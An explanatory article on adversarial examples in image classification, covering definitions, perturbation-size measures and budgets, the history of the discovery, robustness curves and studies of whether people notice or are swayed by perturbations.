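# Adversarial Examples in Image Classification: Small Perturbations That Change a Network's Prediction

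## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately computed change that causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake. In image classification, the task of naming what a picture shows, the altered picture usually looks the same to a person as the original, but a neural network that labelled the original correctly gives it a different and often unrelated label. Researchers first described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and adversarial examples have since become a standard way to test how reliable a classifier is. A later variant keeps the predicted class the same but changes the explanation map, a picture that scores each pixel for its importance to the prediction.

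### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a vector x of 784 values, one per pixel. The stored values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Two pictures of the same size are two points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the difference between them is a vector with a length.

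Most experiments on adversarial examples use one of three public image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values each) in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The commonly used part of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

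For each class i, the classifier computes a score sᵢ(x), and its prediction f(x) is the class with the highest score. Neural networks commonly pass the scores through the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. Training also requires a loss L(x, y), which measures the error when the correct class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

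During training an algorithm holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so as to bring the loss down. An attacker can exchange the roles, holding the weights fixed and working out how the loss changes as each pixel value changes. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), a vector with one entry per pixel value. For a small change δ,

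L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL(x, y) · δ.

A change in the direction of the gradient raises the loss, while a change of the same length at right angles to it has almost no effect.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker can alter each image within a stated limit. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. In practice, researchers measure robust accuracy with a particular attack, so the result is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

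### The definition

Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly, so that f(x) = y, and write δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the perturbation may have under a chosen measure of size. The condition on the values keeps x + δ a valid image. A person should also still assign the altered image to class y, but nobody has a formula for human judgement, so the definition uses a small budget as a proxy.

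Some definitions of an adversarial example don't require the change to be small. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025, defines one as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" of a model at deployment time. It mentions size only when discussing evasion attacks, which produce these samples, and notes there that a minimal perturbation is often enough. The broader definition suits a taxonomy that also covers malicious software and network traffic, where an altered file must still work but its appearance doesn't matter. For images, a definition that limits the size of the change is more useful, because without that limit an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

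An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong class scores higher than the correct one, that is, when the largest score among the other classes exceeds the correct class's score, s_y(x + δ). A targeted attack succeeds only when a chosen wrong class t has the highest score, which is harder to achieve. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks. They reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users, so the term can mean different things in the security literature and in computer vision.

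Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can read the network's weights and compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees at most the network's outputs, either the predicted class or the scores. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. They concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but justify studying it as a worst-case test. Total ignorance is also unrealistic. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an image classifier knows its inputs are pixels, and that someone attacking an animal classifier can guess it was trained on pictures of animals. A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only with a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

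### The discovery in deep networks

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group set out to interpret what deep networks had learned, not to study security, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it to another class. They expected the change to affect the background or the structure of the object. If changing the prediction from car to ostrich had required drawing feathers, the result would have shown which features the network used to recognize ostriches.

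Behind this lay an assumption so natural that few people had tested it. Tiny changes to a picture do not normally change what it shows, so a network that generalises well to new images should give the correct class a high probability everywhere in the close neighbourhood of a training image. To check, Szegedy and colleagues posed an optimisation problem for an image x and a target class t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1,

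where ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to find an approximate one. The distances they reported are for that reason upper bounds, and a still closer misclassified image may exist.

They ran the search on several small MNIST classifiers, on AlexNet (which had achieved the best results on ImageNet the year before) and on a network of about a billion parameters trained on unlabelled images from YouTube. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They showed a set of randomly chosen pictures, all of which AlexNet classified as "ostrich" after the change.

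"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measures distortion as the root-mean-square change per value, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n), where x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and n is the number of values in each. Over 64 AlexNet examples, the distortion averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

### Why random noise does not have the same effect

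The MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues show that the networks were especially vulnerable to computed changes, rather than fragile under any disturbance. Computed changes with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, left it at 51%, although the noisy digits were hardly readable.

Noise that strong is an extreme case, and their results for weaker noise allow a closer comparison. The table gives error rates on the training images for four of their six classifiers.

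| Classifier | Error, unaltered | Error, noise of 0.1 | Error, noise of 0.3 | Average computed distortion that gives 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, moderate weight penalty | 10% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 0.1 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with a classifier on top | 0.57% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.086 |

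The network with two layers of 100 units made no errors under noise of 0.1, but got every image wrong under a computed change a little over half that size. In a separate experiment on test images, the noise and the computed changes were almost the same size. Three networks had error rates of 2.0% to 2.1% on unaltered images. Their error rates rose to between 2.2% and 2.6% under noise of 0.06, and to 100% under computed changes of 0.058 to 0.062.

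These were small networks without the convolutional layers usual in image recognition. The linear classifier in the first row has no hidden layers, so depth cannot be the whole cause. Penalising large weights during training helped somewhat. The linear classifier with the heaviest penalty needed an average distortion of 0.14, but it misclassified 20% of the unaltered test digits, compared with 7.4% for the one with the lightest penalty.

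Noise can be much larger than a computed change and still do less because it is spread over all 784 dimensions. Along any one fixed direction, the typical size of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is only σ. A computed change can put its whole length into a single direction, and with a distortion of 0.06 that length is 0.06 × √784, or about 1.7. A linear classifier's choice between two classes depends only on movement along one direction, so a computed change of 0.06 moves the input further toward the other class than noise of standard deviation 1 typically does. Deep networks are not linear, but the measurements follow the same pattern.

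Harmful directions are therefore rare among all possible directions, yet every image in these experiments had at least one. A network can do well when a developer tests it with random noise and still fail on every image under attack. Ordinary sensor noise of this size is also very unlikely to cause the failure by accident, so someone has to compute the change. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would seldom find. They conjectured that the pockets are extremely improbable yet lie near almost every image, much as the rational numbers lie near every real number. This would explain how adversarial examples could coexist with high accuracy on test images, but they said that they did not know how often the pockets occur.

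### Parallel work in computer security

A second group, studying spam and malicious software, developed gradient-based attacks independently. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), dates from 2013 but went online later. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score to change a handwritten "3" into an image that a linear classifier labeled a "7". They used the same method to make malicious PDF files evade detectors, often by adding as few as five to ten keywords.

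Evasion had been studied even earlier, in spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest changes that get a message through. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, then found that adding 150 or fewer words typical of legitimate mail got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters, and that 30 words were enough if the spammer could first send test messages.

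The two groups that discovered adversarial examples in 2013 defined the problem differently. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, while Biggio and colleagues set a maximum distance and looked for the most confident error within it. They reasoned that a sample that barely crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop by shifting the classifier's threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli accept the smallest change as a measure of a network's sensitivity, but they call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal, since a real attacker would use the full permitted distance. To test security, they recommend measuring accuracy at a series of increasing distances, which gives a curve instead of a single number.

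## How large may the perturbation be?

A threat model for images needs a measure of the size of the change δ and a budget ε that caps it. Researchers commonly use four measures. For an image of n values, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th value, they are:

- L∞ size: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value
- L2 size: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the Euclidean length of the change
- L1 size: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, the sum of the absolute changes
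- L0 size: ‖δ‖₀, the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0

A change of (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) to an image of four values has the sizes 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 2, in that order.

An L∞ budget limits the change to each value separately, so the attacker can change every value in the picture faintly at once. An L2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes. The attacker may spread the changes across the picture or concentrate them in a small patch, but doubling the change to one value quadruples its contribution to the sum. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so doubling a change only doubles its contribution. Concentrating the changes therefore uses no more of the budget than spreading them out, and L1 attacks tend to change a few values strongly.

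An L0 budget limits how many values change but not how much each one changes, so a value may go from black to white. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues built an attack with this kind of budget for an MNIST network in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). It produced the chosen wrong class in 97.10% of attempts and changed an average of 4.02% of the values, or about 32 of the 784 in each image. For colour pictures, anyone giving an L0 figure also has to specify whether it counts whole pixels or each pixel's three colour values separately.

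### The usual budgets and their origin

Most published results use one of a few budgets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of defended classifiers with budgets of L∞ 8/255 and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and L∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three, along with L2 3.0 for ImageNet and L1 budgets of 12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet. The usual L∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this budget for MNIST, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, to both train and test networks.

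These numbers rest largely on convention. Croce and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers, on the understanding that no change within the budget should alter the true label. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) wrote in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that they knew of no published reasons for the standard values. MNIST is a partial exception. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) chose an L∞ budget of 0.25 because MNIST pixels are nearly binary, ink or no ink. A classifier should therefore tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and people can easily read the altered digits.

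If pixel values are on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation limit of 0.5 is too large, because an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a result that must have come from testing with a weak attack.

The distance between images of different classes sets a tighter limit. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest such L∞ distance in samples of 10,000 and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs. With a budget of half that distance, the image midway between the two can be reached from either, so no classifier can be right about both throughout the budget. The ceilings are therefore 0.44 for MNIST, about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and about 9/255 for the traffic signs. The usual MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets are below their ceilings, but the MNIST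 budget would exceed the traffic-sign ceiling. A classifier can in principle be right throughout a budget below the ceiling, but people may still notice changes of that size.

### Converting one measure into another

For any change to n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂.

The left-hand limits are exact when only one value changes, and the right-hand limits are exact when all values change by the same amount. ImageNet classifiers often take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, so an L∞ change of 4/255 can have an L2 size of up to √150,528 × 4/255, or 6.09. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 size of up to 1.74.

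The table shows what each budget buys in grey levels, the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

| Images | Budget | Change per value if spread evenly | Most concentrated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ 0.3 | 76.5 levels | no value beyond 76.5 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 8 levels | no value beyond 8 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 2.3 levels | one value by 127.5 levels |
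| CIFAR-10 | L1 12 | 1.0 level | 12 values from black to white |
| ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | 4 levels | no value beyond 4 levels |
| ImageNet | L2 3.0 | 2.0 levels | 9 values from black to white |
| ImageNet | L1 40 | 0.07 levels | 40 values from black to white |

None of the three CIFAR-10 budgets contains another. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255, the full L∞ budget, has an L2 norm more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. A perturbation that changes a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L∞ budget.

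A network that is robust under one measure of perturbation size can be much less robust under another. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run one after another, to test a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L∞ perturbations. Its robust accuracy was 66.5% at the L∞ budget and 64.2% at the L2 budget, but only 9.1% at the L1 budget. Over the whole range of perturbation sizes, it ranked first of 20 networks under L∞ but in the bottom half under L0, L1 and L2. A network trained against L1 perturbations ranked near the top under L0, L1 and L2, and near the bottom under L∞.

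### How concentrated must an L1 perturbation be?

An L1 budget limits the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether L1 attacks depend on the few large changes they tend to make. They kept the L1 budget, ‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, and added a cap on the change to each value, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c. They ran three existing attacks on two ordinarily trained networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, for 18 settings in total. B was 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, well below the 12 and 40 that Scionis and colleagues use.

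In each setting they lowered the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255 and recorded the smallest one at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. That cap was 32/255 or lower in all 18 settings, and 2/255 in two of them. At these caps the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. The 97% partly results from the 95% rule for choosing the caps, so how small the caps could be is more informative.

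Against ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, one attack succeeded on 89.0% of the correctly classified images without a cap on the change to each value, and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Under that cap, a total change of 20 must be spread over at least 1,275 of the image's 150,528 values. Such a perturbation meets the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, and because ‖δ‖₂² ≤ ‖δ‖₁ · ‖δ‖∞, its L2 size is at most 0.56, far below the usual budget of 3.0. An undefended network can thus fail on most images even when the attacker stays within all three of the usual L∞, L2 and L1 budgets.

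An attack has to account for the cap while it searches. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, two attacks that searched within the cap succeeded on 92.2% and 91.9% of images. When Shirian and colleagues instead searched without a cap and then cut the perturbations down to 16/255, the success rates were 46.7% and 3.8%. Cutting removes part of the change after the search is over, so the attack can't move that part elsewhere.

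The percentage of success that an attack retains under a cap also depends on how strong the attack is without one. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that meets the cap also meets the plain L1 budget, so the uncapped attack must have missed successful perturbations that its budget allowed.

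Results varied more for networks trained to resist attack. Against two networks trained on L∞ perturbations, one attack kept less than 95% of its success under every cap. This fits their training, which used small changes across the whole image rather than large changes to a few pixels. But a different attack kept at least 95% of its success against the ImageNet network of the two at a cap of 4/255, so the need for large changes to a few pixels may be due partly to the attack.

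### Units, rounding and clipping

The same number can represent very different changes, depending on the pixel scale. Mądry and colleagues give the MNIST budget as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the CIFAR-10 budget as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On a common scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is about a tenth of the MNIST budget. Converting from the 0-to-1 scale to the 0-to-255 scale multiplies L∞, L2 and L1 sizes by 255 but does not change L0 sizes.

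A change of scale caused by normalisation is harder to spot. Before an image enters the network, software often subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation σ, which turns a pixel change of δ into δ/σ. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated their attack with a perturbation of ε = 0.007 against the ImageNet network GoogLeNet. On a scale from 0 to 1 this would be 1.8 grey levels, but they explain that it equals one level after GoogLeNet's conversion of the pixels. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the perturbation was about a fifth of a standard deviation, not 25.5 grey levels. Shirian and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring every change on the raw image and treating normalisation as part of the classifier.

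Image resolution also affects how much a given budget can change each value, except under L∞. An L2 budget of 3.0, spread evenly, changes each value by 2.0 grey levels at 224 by 224 pixels and by 1.5 at 299 by 299.

Image files store whole grey levels, whereas an attack can compute with any real number between 0 and 1. Saving the result rounds each value to the nearest level, which removes changes of less than half a level. A perturbation that moves every value by exactly 8/255 is unaffected, but an L1 perturbation of 40 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture disappears. Rounding can also enlarge some changes and push a perturbation slightly past its L2 or L1 budget, so the size needs to be checked after the file is saved.

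Goodfellow and colleagues argued that, because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every value changes by less than that. This would justify a budget of about one grey level, an eighth of the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Subtracting from a black pixel has no effect once software clips the result back to 0. Under an L∞ budget of ε, a value xᵢ can change by any amount from max(−ε, −xᵢ) to min(ε, 1 − xᵢ).

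Even apart from clipping, attacks differ in how much of their budget they use, because the budget is only an upper limit. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compares two one-step attacks on small undefended MNIST networks at the same nominal ε. Moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss reduced accuracy by 23.2 percentage points. Adding the input gradient, scaled so that its largest entry equalled ε, reduced accuracy by only 5.5 points. Both perturbations have the same L∞ size, but the scaled gradient changes most values by much less than ε.

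### From a single budget to a curve

A tester can fix a budget, as Biggio's group did, or look for the smallest successful perturbation, as Szegedy's did. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give both as common definitions of robustness. The fixed-budget version averages the worst loss over the test images, that is, the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget. The minimum-perturbation version takes the average or median of

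d(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The distances d(x) give more information, because they determine robust accuracy at every budget. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images with d(x) > ε, where d(x) is 0 for an image the network already misclassifies. Suppose five images have L∞ distances of 0, 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 10/255. Clean accuracy is then 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. Plotting these shares against ε gives the curve that Biggio and Roli recommend.

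Scionis and colleagues estimate the distances with attacks that search directly for the smallest perturbation. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, run a fixed-budget attack repeatedly and use bisection to approximate the smallest ε at which it succeeds. Both methods give upper bounds on the distances, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

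Curves for different networks often cross. Risse and colleagues measured five small CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but were trained by different methods. The table shows the networks' robust accuracy under L∞ attack, calculated from the reported error rates.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
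| Training on a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide-margin training with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide-margin training for L∞ and L1 together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network is the best of the five at 1/255 and the worst of the four defended ones at 8/255, so a paper that reported only one column could support either conclusion, depending on the column. Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, they can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust than the second at every budget on one list and less robust at every budget on the other. Of the 22 robustness papers they checked from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported only one budget.

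The order also changes among stronger networks. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defended networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, all 10 networks moved by at least two places as the L∞ budget varied. Reversals that appeared only beyond the usual budget were rarer, with just one such pair observed under L∞. A ranking by clean accuracy, the point of the curve at ε = 0, may not hold at larger ε either. Yadav and colleagues found that a large image network had higher clean accuracy than a small one but lost robust accuracy faster as ε grew.

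A curve's shape can also show that training was fitted to one budget. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 0.3, resisted attacks well up to that budget but lost accuracy sharply soon after it. Risse and colleagues saw a similar bend near the training budget in other MNIST networks. They warn that a training method may push the decision boundary just past the tested distance and add little robustness beyond it.

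Robust accuracies measured at different budgets generally cannot rank two networks. If network A has 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 and network B has 50% at 8/255, either could be more robust at a common budget. A comparison is possible only when the network tested at the larger budget scores higher, because robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows. If B had scored 65% at 8/255, it would score at least 65% at 4/255 and beat A there. This assumes that both networks were tested with attacks of similar strength.

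Carlini and colleagues say that attackers must also stay within the measure and budget stated for a defence. If its designers claim robustness up to an L2 size of 1.5, adversarial examples with L∞ sizes below 0.1 do not refute the claim, because on CIFAR-10 they could have L2 sizes of up to 5.5. Such examples may still show that the defence is of limited practical use.

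## Can people see the perturbation, and must an attack be invisible?

Papers on adversarial examples often call the perturbation imperceptible, but the definition only limits its size. A viewer may notice a faint grain over a photograph of a panda and still see a panda, so the correct label has not changed. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues describe the belief that adversarial examples must be imperceptible as a common misunderstanding.

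Visibility still matters because the usual reason for keeping a perturbation small is to make the attack hard to notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their attacks by an Lp size (L0, L1, L2 or L∞). About half of the 27 did so because other papers did, and a fifth assumed without evidence that Lp size matched human perception.

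### Pixel distance and visibility

A picture can change a lot in pixel distance without looking different. Suppose a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has a vertical edge between a black area and a white one. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel turns a column from white to black, so 224 pixels, or 672 values, change by the full range. The L2 size of this change is √672, or about 26, more than eight times the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0, yet hardly anyone would see the difference. By contrast, a 20-by-20-pixel patch of fine stripes that changes each value by 8 grey levels has an L2 size of only 1.1. The stripes would probably be invisible on grass, but they can show on a smooth sky.

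*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows that a perturbation can be large in Lp norm and still leave a picture looking much like the original. Slightly rotating and shifting two 32 by 32 pixel pictures, one of a dog and one of a horse, changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each. The L2 norm of the perturbation was at least 15.83 and the largest change to a single value was at least 0.87, about 32 and 28 times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. A network classified the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck.

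They then tested the opposite case, in which the Lp size is small but people see something else. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 pictures, choosing from ten classes. Some participants saw unaltered pictures, some saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and some saw ones altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

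| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 of 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The MNIST result is the most damaging, because attacks in earlier papers changed about as many pixels. Changing thirty-five pixels is enough to redraw a digit, and one of the researchers did this by hand in a photo editor. The CIFAR-10 limits, however, are far above those now in use. The L2 limit of 6 is twelve times the usual one, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues took the 0.1 from Goodfellow's group, who had applied it to preprocessed values, where it corresponds to fewer grey levels. Sharif's group accepts that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people.

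### When do viewers first notice a change?

Sen and colleagues measured visibility by showing participants a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and having them press an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. The researchers used ten perturbations per photograph. Two came from gradient-based attacks, and the other eight changed chosen sets of pixels, such as a central rectangle, scattered dots or the animal's eyes. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all four attention checks.

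Participants noticed different perturbations of the same photograph at widely different Lp sizes, so people do not judge a change by its Lp size alone. On the panda, the median L1 size at which they noticed a one-step attack was about 120 times the median for 96 scattered dots. On the cat, they noticed a change to a rectangle of 101 by 101 pixels when its values had moved by 12 levels, but a change to one of 8 by 12 pixels only at 35 levels.

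No Lp size can fully predict whether people will notice a perturbation. When a perturbation changes s values by the same amount a, its Lp size is a · s^(1/p), regardless of where those values are in the image. In the cat image, participants noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 37 levels when the values lay around the eyes and 62 levels when they were scattered at random. This difference depends on where the viewer looks, which no choice of p can account for. Among the measures that Sen and colleagues tested, the L3 size came closest to people's judgements, though it still varied considerably.

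Their data also allow a rough check of the usual budgets. The one-step attack changes almost every value by the same amount, so the median L1 size at which participants noticed it on the panda can be expressed as 4.0 grey levels per value. That is the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet and half the one for CIFAR-10. Detection was easier for the participants than for someone who sees only the altered picture, because they knew that a change was coming and could return to the original.

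Smaller studies also find that Lp size is a poor measure of how different an altered picture looks to people. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people looked at up to 20 altered versions of a picture and picked the five most like the original. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by L1 size. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues had people rate how faithful adversarial images were to the originals, and published the ratings so that others could look for a better measure.

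### SSIM and LPIPS

Two measures of perceived similarity appear often in this literature. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two pictures x and x′ in small windows and averages the results. Within each window it multiplies three terms, for brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁) · (2σσ′ + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂) · (c + C₃)/(σσ′ + C₃).

Here μ and μ′ are the means of the two pictures' pixel values in the window, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of those values, c is the covariance between the two pictures, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1.

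LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two pictures by passing each through a trained neural network and measuring how far apart their activations are in several layers. The standard version weights these differences to fit people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Identical pictures score 0, and a higher score means a more visible difference.

Both measures have failings. Sharif and colleagues found that the slightly rotated horse had an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original. A portrait in which they had swapped the faces of two actors scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 they got by adding noise to the original portrait. Sen and colleagues also rejected SSIM on statistical grounds, because different perturbations became noticeable at different SSIM values.

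The evidence for LPIPS is better. A human study in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested L∞ and L2 attacks, attacks that alter the picture in its JPEG-encoded form, spatial warping, recolouring and two attacks built on LPIPS itself, each at three strengths. How easily people detected the changes correlated closely with LPIPS computed using AlexNet (r = 0.94). Sen and colleagues had found that distances between a network's internal activations matched perception poorly, but they used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network their two attacks targeted. An attack is likely to change that layer's activations much more than its visibility would suggest.

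*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) measures the 8/255 budget on both scales. It tests an attack on four models that answer questions about pictures. The attack changes a model's confidence without changing its answer, but it works under the usual L∞ limit, so the visibility of its perturbations is relevant here. The paper compares these perturbations with the effects of two harmless operations, saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and cropping it by two pixels before resizing.

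| Change to the picture | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG copy | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack changes a picture on average about eleven times as much as JPEG compression does and nearly as much as the crop does. Measured by SSIM, it changes the picture much less than the crop does, which is consistent with SSIM's sensitivity to small movements. The effect varies widely between pictures, and the most strongly affected one had an LPIPS of 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small, report that it is visible on close inspection in a minority of pictures, and "make no claim of invisibility".

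### Do perturbations sway people?

A person might notice nothing and still lean toward the class the attacker chose. Elsayed and colleagues looked for this effect by giving people very little time. They gave ten ImageNet networks a first layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, and then computed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32 grey levels, which is four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit and large enough for people to notice.

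Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves its strength and texture but almost eliminates its effect on networks.

Most participants made more errors on attacked pictures than on controls. This was true of 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. In the cat and dog group, 29 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants,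 the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher under attack than with the control (95% confidence interval), a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d = 0.66).

People might make more errors only because the perturbation hides useful parts of the picture. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an airplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog, and made people choose between cat and dog. In all three pairs of classes, participants chose the attacker's class more often than chance. Hidden detail alone would not favour either wrong answer. With unlimited time, however, people generally still recognised the true class in the attacked pictures.

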